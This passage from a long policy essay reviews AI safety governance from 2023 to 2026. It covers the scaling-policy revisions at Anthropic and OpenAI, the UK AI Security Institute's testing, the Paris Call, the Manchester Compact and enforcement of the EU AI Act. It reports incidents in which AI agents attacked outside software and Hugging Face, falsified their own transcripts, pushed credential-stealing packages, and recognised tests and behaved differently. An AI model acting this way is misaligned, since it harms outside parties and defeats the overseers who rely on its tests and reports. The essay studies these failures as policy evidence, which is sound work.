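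The October 2024 version dropped fixed tests and instead required Anthropic to argue that a model was far enough from the danger level. It also demoted one threshold, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, to a "checkpoint" that would trigger more testing but no automatic safeguards. Anthropic admitted at the time that it had fallen short of the first version in small ways, such as finishing a set of tests three days late. The new version doubled the interval between tests to six months.

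In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, mainly against chemical and biological weapons. That same month it narrowed the level's security standard, so that it no longer had to protect its models from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the relevant threats came mostly from users who got round a model's restrictions, and much less from stolen models. That may be right, but the company changed the standard just as it first had to meet it.

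The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its models had approached some thresholds, but the tests weren't good enough to show whether they had crossed them. Governments had moved slowly. A single company might be unable to put in place the safeguards planned for later levels, and Anthropic said that making them easy to satisfy would have defeated their purpose. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

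Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead, and also if all its close competitors have strong safety measures. The first commitment lasts only as long as the lead. Anthropic remains free to pause at other times and says it would strongly consider doing so.

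The July revision also shows how hard it is to write a threshold for AI that speeds up its own development. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's researchers, or if AI has helped to double the overall rate of progress. Suppose progress normally multiplies a model's effective training ninefold each year, but humans alone could now manage only threefold, and AI tools make up the difference. AI would be contributing as much as all the humans, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because overall progress had not sped up. The company reasons that a steady trend may well continue. Someone who fears runaway self-improvement would want a threshold that is reached earlier.

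OpenAI faced a similar test in the summer of 2026. By mid-August it had early evidence that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its own safety framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising that framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the level, and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it. The threshold worked much as the critics had predicted, since the company responded to the model crossing it by explaining how it would proceed.

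### Pauses without a threshold

Both companies stopped some training in 2026, but there is no clear case of a threshold in a published policy forcing them to. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentions both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra, so the threshold may have played some part. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training again in September, after a model got around its security and reached the internet.

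Anthropic's first pause also followed incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, reported that the company suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks and had resumed most of them by September. Anthropic had previously argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules.

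Anthropic's second pause looks more like what Hubinger had in mind. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. The company waited because it had "recently decided" to require a higher standard, which it did not yet meet. The pause was conditional, but Anthropic chose the condition at the time and could have chosen differently.

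Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad-hoc decisions to slow down".

Hubinger had always said that governments would need to intervene, and they partly did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The laws require companies to publish them but do not include the hard stop in Hubinger's plan. Events since early 2025 support a reviewer of his post, who wrote then that voluntary scaling policies were not "pauses done right", though policies enforced by international regulation roughly could be.

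### If nobody can control it

The objection that safety rules legitimize further scaling is more serious if safe superintelligence is impossible. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that humans cannot keep control of AI that is much more intelligent than they are. Stop AI wants a permanent ban for much the same reason. If they are right, a duty of reasonable care makes no sense for superintelligence, because no amount of care would be enough. Building it would be just as wrong for a company that followed every rule.

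Yet a rule whose condition can never be met amounts to a ban. Yampolskiy made this point on Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2024. He wanted a pause to last until developers could demonstrate certain safety abilities, however long that took, and said the pause would become permanent if he was right that they never could. Hubinger had suggested much the same to people who wanted a full stop. So someone who thinks control is impossible can accept a conditional rule, provided that whoever applies it never makes a mistake.

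If every superintelligent system is dangerous, an inspector who approves any of them makes an error. Suppose the inspector wrongly approves one in twenty, and companies submit twenty over the years. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one system gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Companies can also improve their applications after each refusal and press for an easier test. Stop AI's demand for an agency staffed only by people who believe control is impossible would make this kind of error less likely, though it sounds fanatical.

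SB 1047 would have done badly by this measure, because each company would have decided whether its own model passed. Someone with these beliefs might still have welcomed the delay or the protection for whistleblowers, so this weakness doesn't settle whether they should have opposed the bill. It is unclear whether Yampolskiy or Stop AI took a public position on SB 1047, and their general views aren't enough to infer one.

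MIRI is more open to allowing development eventually. Soares wrote in 2023 that current methods would not scale safely to superintelligence and that "wildly different" ones were needed. A rule that allowed development once such methods were found would be acceptable in principle, though he doubted that officials could recognise them.

### Whether the rules changed anything

OpenAI released GPT-4 six months before anyone had published a responsible scaling policy, so these policies can't have started the race to scale, although they may have made it harder to stop. Several leading companies also fought SB 1047, which would be odd if they had seen it as a valuable licence to scale. Their opposition is only moderately good evidence that safety rules don't legitimise scaling, because a company can resent the cost of a rule and still boast of obeying it.

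Amodei's case shows how hard it is to separate the effect of rules from what people already believed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for laws requiring risk assessments, outside evaluators and limits on the speed of development, and wrote that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". A campaigner for a halt may see this as using safety rules to legitimize further development, with careful building offered as the alternative to not building. But by his own account, he decided long before Anthropic existed that the risk depended on how people built AI. The rules express a view he already held, though they may help him spread it.

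After three years of responsible scaling policies, the people who know them best do not seem convinced that companies can manage the pace of AI development alone. Nolan reported that in the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Amodei signed it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

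A conditional rule can also help campaigners by giving them a breach to point to. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that when Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026, many outsiders who followed it closely concluded that it had broken its commitments. Some decided that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Without the 2023 policy, ControlAI would have lacked the best example for its original claim that voluntary commitments were insufficient. Anthropic's explanation that it could not safely hold back alone is also a good argument for a law that binds everyone.

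But Anthropic faced little beyond criticism for the breach, and campaigners may not have another like it to cite. The company now sets many of its safety goals as public targets that it calls "not hard commitments", so missing one would be embarrassing but wouldn't break a promise. A company can't rewrite a statute this way, but SB 1047 would have let each company write and revise its own safety protocol. Campaigners could therefore have pointed to a breach only if the company had first promised something definite.

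## Safety institutes, summits and company pledges

Campaigners can catch a company breaking a safety promise only if someone outside the company can find out what its models do. Government safety institutes are one way to find out. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) quotes Rishi Sunak, who created Britain's institute as prime minister, as saying that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". But an institute that only tests models leaves companies free to build more powerful ones, so anyone who wants a halt has to ask whether the institute's findings make one more likely.

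### How an institute tests a model

The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, governments could not regulate AI well until they understood it better, and the institute would supply the evidence. The institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years.

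The institute can test a model only if the company agrees to provide access, ideally before release. Staff then give the model tasks that resemble dangerous activities, such as breaking into a simulated computer network to retrieve hidden data. They run each task many times because a model can behave differently each time. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* explains that staff also switch off some safety filters to learn what a model can do without restrictions. They share their findings with the company and the government, and publish some of them.

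Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes the institute's findings as non-binding and notes that Britain, unlike the European Union, has no single AI law. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it might find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The UK institute, the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, published alarming results six days later. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that two ministers then wrote to businesses across the country and told their boards to make cybersecurity a priority. The government could warn possible victims, but no AI law let it tell Anthropic what to do with the model.

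The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which Bourgon hoped in 2023 would get the power to stop dangerous projects. The department renamed it in June 2025 and told it to test models under voluntary agreements with companies. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called on the United States to create a watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown across the industry, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Since he asked for a new body, the centre presumably could not already do this.

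The two institutes also use different methods. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both submitted models to the British institute and objected to the lack of a common standard. Their complaint is reasonable, but a company can also use it to dismiss an unwelcome result as a quirk of one institute's method.

### What a clean result is worth

In November 2024 Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI published two papers on the limits of testing. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argued that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. A model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can, but one that fails might still succeed if someone with more time or better tools tried. Barnett and Thiergart also doubted that tests could predict what later models would do, or reliably assess the danger from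 systems that act on their own.

Their other paper, *Declare and Justify*, proposed that governments require developers to state the assumptions behind their tests, for example that the testers had thought of every serious threat and had drawn out the model's full abilities. Development would stop if the tests showed unacceptable danger or if the developer could not justify the assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart thought nobody could yet justify many of the assumptions, so a strict regulator could have used the rule to halt development.

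The Mythos tests in 2026 support their point about upper bounds. The model did better when the institute gave it more computing power, which suggests the testers had not found its limit. PauseAI had also allowed for this problem in its 2024 proposal. It wanted independent experts to check every model for dangerous capabilities before release, but added that "fully relying on model evaluations is not enough". Under the proposal, a company whose model passed would still need permission to train a larger one.

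A test that finds no misconduct proves little, even when a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. If an institute runs a task 122 times and sees no misconduct, it can rule out only rates above about 2.4 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The model could still misbehave in 2 per cent of such tasks, or about 20 in every thousand.

The calculation fails if the model recognises the test. This matters most in tests of what a model will choose to do, which is harder to measure than what it can do. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls such tests "still nascent". *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that gave four models opportunities to sabotage safety research at a simulated AI company. The researchers confirmed no sabotage, but two of the models could tell tests from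 real use when asked to.

Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong user cheema (2026) collected figures from Anthropic's audits. In 43 per cent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a choice it made, compared with 32 per cent for the earlier Opus 5. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the figures, but cheema complains that it gave little or no estimate of whether the models behaved better or worse as a result.

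Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the cases it classifies as real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 43 per cent of tests, the testers will see misconduct in 5.7 per cent of runs, which should still alarm them. If it recognises 95 per cent, they will see misconduct in 0.5 per cent of runs, and several dozen runs will probably include none.

Testers may also run out of time. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, warns that if AI takes over more AI research, models could improve faster than anyone can measure them.

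### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. During a routine cybersecurity test, AI agents had started acting against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into outside software. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. According to its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the incident caused no real-world harm.

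The institute had run the task 122 times with several models, and agents had overstepped in ten of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. If both counts use the same definition of overstepping, the other models together overstepped in one of their 79 runs.

Researchers at the institute then recreated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problems were worst in Mythos 5, but other companies' models had them too. In this case the belief that everything was a test went together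 with bad behaviour, so testers can't assume that models behave better when they think they are being tested.

This is unusually good evidence for campaigners who expect extinction by default. Bourgon told senators in 2023 that nobody can read from a model's numbers what it will try to do. Three years later, before a disaster had happened, a government body recorded a leading model doing something serious that nobody had asked it to do. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation.

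It is much weaker evidence that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The testers had disabled safeguards and deliberately left the model connected to the internet, so a sceptic can say the main failure was poor containment. The institute responded by improving its security and monitoring, which would be necessary whether or not the sceptic is right.

Newer Claude models also behaved better in the reruns. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training had improved the models or the models had recognised the test. Running the same test again cannot settle this alone. People who think present methods can be made safe will probably credit the training, while campaigners for a halt will probably suspect that the models recognised the test.

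No law attached any consequence to the result, and Anthropic went on to produce Mythos 5.2. Under Barnett and Thiergart's rule, the company would have had to justify the assumptions behind its tests or stop development.

### Holding Google to its word

PauseAI found another use for a weak measure in 2025, when its British branch accused Google of breaking a pledge. Google and other leading companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They promised to test their models for severe risks, to consider the findings of independent testers "as appropriate", and to explain how governments and other outsiders took part. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits that each company would set for itself. Many did at least write the safety frameworks they had promised. The *International AI Safety Report*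 (2025) counted at least 12 companies with one, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a report on its safety tests, calling the release experimental. It published a first account of the tests about a month later. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* describes a demonstration over the delay, held outside the company's London office, which was the group's largest protest until then. PauseAI UK's members also emailed their MPs, and on 29 August the group published an open letter to Hassabis signed by 60 parliamentarians.

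In their letter, the lawmakers wrote that releasing the model without details of its testing "sets a dangerous precedent", according to Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, and TIME, which saw the letter before publication. They also complained that Google had not said whether the UK institute was among the testers. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside experts, including the institute, had tested the model. But it confirmed to TIME that it had not given the institute access before release.

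Google could argue that "as appropriate" let it choose its testers, and that an experimental release did not need a full report. The second argument is weak because the public could already use the model. Critics of the letter pointed out that Meta and xAI published less about their tests than Google did. But PauseAI UK had a practical reason to choose Google, since DeepMind is the only leading AI developer headquartered in Britain, so British lawmakers could expect it to care what they thought.

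Google seems to have changed its practice. When it announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had given the UK institute early access. It may have planned to do so anyway, so the change may not be entirely due to the letter. The number of parliamentarians who have signed the letter has since risen to 63.

The campaign avoided a problem that supporters of SB 1047 had faced. PauseAI did not have to defend the Seoul commitments as adequate, because it was only asking Google to do what it had promised. Lawmakers could sign without believing that AI would cause human extinction or supporting a pause, so their signatures don't show that they held either view. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) quotes Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for digital rights, as saying that "voluntary safety promises only work if they're transparent". A more transparent promise might satisfy her. Lord Browne,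 a former defence secretary, warned of "a dangerous race" if companies treated their commitments as optional, which is closer to an argument for a law.

### ControlAI and the promised British law

ControlAI was already campaigning for such a law. It asks British lawmakers to sign a statement saying that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and that the government should keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Labour made that promise in its 2024 election manifesto. Browne had signed the statement by December 2025.

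The statement calls for less than the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants. But it mentions that leading scientists and company heads have warned of extinction, so it is much closer than SB 1047 to the frankness Soares recommends. Its weakness is the phrase "binding regulation", which could mean a ban, a licence or a duty to publish safety plans. A lawmaker who signed could vote for the mildest of these and still feel they had kept their promise.

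Da Rui and Fournes call ControlAI a "reformer", which works inside institutions, and PauseAI a "change agent", which organises the public. These are two of the four roles that the activist Bill Moyer thought every lasting movement needed. The Hassabis letter shows that these roles overlap, because PauseAI's volunteers did the lobbying themselves.

The campaign has not yet produced a law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

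### The Paris Call

In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted leaders and AI executives to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. This time, companies signed as well as governments.

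The companies' commitments were weaker than the September demand. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) says that developers will support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and will have mechanisms for shutting down the models they control, including during training. Like SB 1047's shutdown duty, the shutdown commitment does not cover copies outside a developer's control, and it gives no government the right to order a shutdown. The declaration also promises safe channels for whistleblowers and shared warnings about serious incidents, and it mentions loss of control as a risk.

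*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and leaving out Sakana AI. On either count, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, said the Call lacks teeth. Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. In 2025, CeSIA had helped organise an appeal for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on robustly enforced "red lines", things that AI must never do or be used for. These would restrict AI much more than the Call does, but they would not necessarily halt the development of more powerful models.

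It is unclear what PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI thought of the Call, but its terms fall far short of what all three demand. It also gives some support to the claim that safety rules make further scaling look acceptable. The signatories wrote that their ambition was to "lay the necessary foundations for safe adoption", which presents safety as a way to get more people to use AI. Campaigners could still find the text useful because it commits OpenAI and Anthropic to being able to stop a training run, and PauseAI could quote that commitment if either company ever said it couldn't.

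### The Manchester Compact

The UK's AI Security Institute (2026) presented its evidence to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter dated 29 November. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the institute's leaders as writing that there are "no known methods" for making sure that a model always does what its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the institute thought current methods had "significant limitations". Soares would probably agree with these assessments, though he would draw a much stronger conclusion.

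Burnham had the letter published on 30 November, the day he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would try to agree with other countries during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
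- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

A G20 compact could reach the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, both of which stayed out of the Paris Call. But Burnham offered the institute's tests to companies as support, and did not say that companies would have to accept them or act on the results.

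The proposal has a drawback for ControlAI. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill. This looks like crowding out, because ministers can now respond to demands for the law they promised by pointing to negotiations that may take all of 2027. It isn't a clear case, since the government had been slow to produce a bill before the Compact became known, and ControlAI itself thinks that a prohibition must eventually be international.

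The first guardrail could be much stronger than Burnham seems to intend. If AI must do what people want, and the government's experts know of no way to ensure this, a strict reading would forbid companies to build more powerful systems until someone finds one, which is close to what PauseAI demands. The third guardrail suggests a looser reading, in which developers keep building while experts check how well they manage the risks. Campaigners who want the strict version would have to get it into the text before the G20 agrees on the Compact, because afterwards each government could choose the reading it preferred.

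## The EU AI Act: defending a law that does not stop development

In November 2023, when the European Union was about to settle the text of its AI Act, three governments asked to exempt the most powerful models. ControlAI campaigned to keep those models in the law, even though the clauses it was defending would let companies keep scaling. Weeks earlier, it had tried to stop the Bletchley summit from endorsing policies that allowed the same thing.

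### The exemption that failed

The Act originally covered AI systems with a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, lawmakers added rules for the general-purpose models, then usually called foundation models, on which companies build such systems. According to *Protect the EU AI Act* by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Germany, France and Italy wanted to exempt these models entirely, presumably to protect European developers such as Aleph Alpha and Mistral AI. Supporters of the exemption preferred codes of conduct and "model cards", in which developers describe their own models. FLI objected that companies can ignore a voluntary code or leave it, as X (formerly Twitter) had left the EU's code on disinformation.

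ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* argues that the exemption would have left the most powerful and dangerous AI unregulated and made small businesses liable for harm from models they had only built on. ControlAI says it drew media and public attention to the proposal and defeated it.

ControlAI doesn't describe what its staff did, and many others also opposed the exemption. FLI was making the same case, and the European Digital SME Alliance had complained on behalf of 45,000 businesses. The Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* describes a joint letter supporting a plan from Spain, which was chairing the talks among governments. The European Parliament also had a cross-party position that foundation models should carry legal duties. Negotiators kept the models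 in the Act in early December, but with so many opponents, the exemption might well have failed without ControlAI.

ControlAI doesn't say in its account whether the clauses went far enough, but the group clearly wanted more. That autumn, Miotti and Wasil were calling for a global cap on computing power, which the Act does not include.

The campaign made sense even for someone who thinks safety rules make scaling look acceptable. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of a halt at 10 per cent with no AI Act, 9.8 per cent with an Act that covers the most powerful models, and 9 per cent with an Act that exempts them, because an exemption would suggest that even these models need no rules. By November 2023 the EU was very likely to pass some version of the Act, so only the last two figures mattered. The pessimist should have defended the clauses while wishing that nobody had written them. SB 1047's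 drafters, by contrast, could choose what to propose.

Soares would probably have disliked the argument about small businesses, because it could persuade a legislator who had never heard of superintelligence and would still know nothing about it afterward.

### Which models the Act covers

The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means they are capable enough to do large-scale harm. Under *Article 51*, officials presume that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also add a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact, which partly addresses Newsom's complaint about SB 1047.

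The text of *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the developers of these models four main duties:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its hardware against attack.

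The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks developers must address, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not. The code is voluntary, but the law requires companies to meet the duties it covers, which was not true of the codes that FLI criticised in 2023. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting those duties.

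*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the commitments, under which signatories write a safety framework, specify how much systemic risk they will accept, and use that limit to decide "whether or not to proceed" with developing, selling or using a model. They also send the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, which is earlier than SB 1047 required. The code therefore obliges every signatory to consider stopping, but each company sets its own limit, and none needs the office's approval to begin training.

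The threshold is in dispute. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany, two of the three governments behind the 2023 exemption, were pushing to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption, so supporting a higher threshold doesn't necessarily mean opposing the law. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that he expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to a change. The figure was still in the law at the end of July.

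A higher threshold would probably still cover the newest frontier models, so the change would matter little to someone who mainly fears those. PauseAI has more to lose, because the current threshold creates a legal category that nearly matches the limit PauseAI wants.

### Powers that began in August 2026

Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment of July 2026 postponed most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers or police use, to December 2027. Systems inside products such as medical devices have until August 2028. The amendment did not postpone enforcement for general-purpose models, and it gave the AI Office more systems to supervise.

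Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes powers that increase in stages. The office can first demand documents. If those don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code. Finally, it can seek changes to the model or its removal from the market. *Article 93*, in the European Commission's current text, provides that the Commission "may request" a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Christoph reads this as a power to require these steps, backed by fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $20 million for a first violation in the earlier SB 1047 example.

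The Commission can also make a company's safety promises binding if the company offers them during talks about a systemic risk. Anthropic could not have dropped its promise to pause so easily if the Commission had made it binding.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask for "mitigation measures" when an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, but it doesn't mention training. Because the Act covers risks from development, an official who read the article broadly might argue that a pause in training is one such measure, though nobody has tested that reading. The specific power to withdraw a model applies only to models already on the market.

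The office is also small for the job. Fortune (2026) reported that it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, while Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to The Next Web, the EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June 2026. The new powers should reduce such delays, because a company can now be fined just for blocking an evaluation.

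### PauseAI at the European Parliament

PauseAI treats the Act as a beginning. In its call for a demonstration in Brussels on 23 February 2026, it said the EU had "already shown leadership with the AI Act" and must now go further. It wanted the EU to open negotiations on a global treaty that would pause frontier development until safety research had demonstrably progressed. It also asked for monitoring of computing power, compulsory safety evaluations and enforceable red lines before companies scale further.

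The group held a conference inside the Parliament the same day, with Ondřej Kolář, a Czech member, as co-host and the computer scientist Stuart Russell as the main speaker. Maxime Fournes told the audience that the Act was important but "was not designed to address the existential risk" from the race to superintelligence, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. He asked them to support a pause. His speech came much closer to what Soares recommends than the August 2024 appeal for SB 1047 did, because he made clear that the existing law would not satisfy PauseAI.

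Eight of the Parliament's 720 members attended. PauseAI's two accounts emphasise different things about one of them, Saskia Bricmont. The report of the event quotes her saying that "political momentum is gathering towards a moratorium" and that politicians should work with the companies' chief executives on a framework. Da Rui and Fournes stress that she felt unable to act without public support. She may well have said both, but Da Rui and Fournes had a reason to emphasise the need for public support, because they were raising money to build it. About 100 people joined the demonstration outside, which is not yet enough to sway a politician.

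Da Rui and Fournes report that the conference led Brando Benifei, who had helped get the Act through Parliament, to suggest extending the code of practice towards conditional limits on development above certain levels of capability. This would be a European version of the plan Evan Hubinger described in 2023, with shared thresholds in place of each company's own. Benifei's suggestion is some of the best evidence for the stepping-stone argument, because one of the Act's main negotiators was proposing to add something like a conditional halt to it.

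It was still one politician's suggestion, and the code may be the wrong place for such a limit. Companies that signed the current version could refuse to sign a stricter one and show the Commission in another way that they meet their legal duties. The Act requires them to assess and reduce risk but sets no fixed limit on capability, so a firm limit would probably require amending the Act.

### What OpenAI told the AI Office

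The Act's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Of the roughly 1,200 AI agents involved, about 700 took part in the attack, and some falsified their own transcripts. OpenAI told both the AI Office and the public. Herbosch (2026) explains why it is unclear whether the law required these disclosures in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, published by the Institute for Law & AI.

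The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers seem to read "property" as physical objects, and the agents damaged none. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but neither binds a court.

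The second doubt is whether the Act covers the models involved. It applies mainly to models that a company has put on the EU market, and an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released it on 9 July, before the agents got into Hugging Face. Herbosch thinks Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might not have had to report anything. For people who expect extinction by default, this is a serious gap, because a company would have a superintelligent model in its own data centres before it could sell one.

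OpenAI could have reported the problem earlier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. Reporting it then might have prevented the attack, but the Act doesn't clearly require companies to report near misses. OpenAI also filed no formal report about a separate incident that month, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* and said that the AI Office knew about the incident anyway. Since OpenAI also made the Hugging Face attack public, the AI Office may have learned little from the duty to report that it would not have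 learned from the news.

The office could do almost nothing with the disclosure at first, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in late August, its first regulatory move under the Act. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests because the office thought the documents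 they had volunteered were insufficient. Lawyers were still disputing whether the Act covered these incidents, as Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

If the answers are alarming, the office can evaluate Sol, ask OpenAI to isolate its tests better, or ask it to withdraw Sol from Europe. The office can't ask OpenAI to withdraw the internal model, because OpenAI never put that model on sale. OpenAI itself decided to pause training after the attack.

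Campaigners may never see what the office learns, because the Act requires it to keep what companies report confidential. PauseAI could therefore get more material for a protest from OpenAI's public statements than from the law. But the office may share some of the information with American regulators. That would be useful practice if governments ever had to check each other's compliance with a halt.

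### What a halt could use

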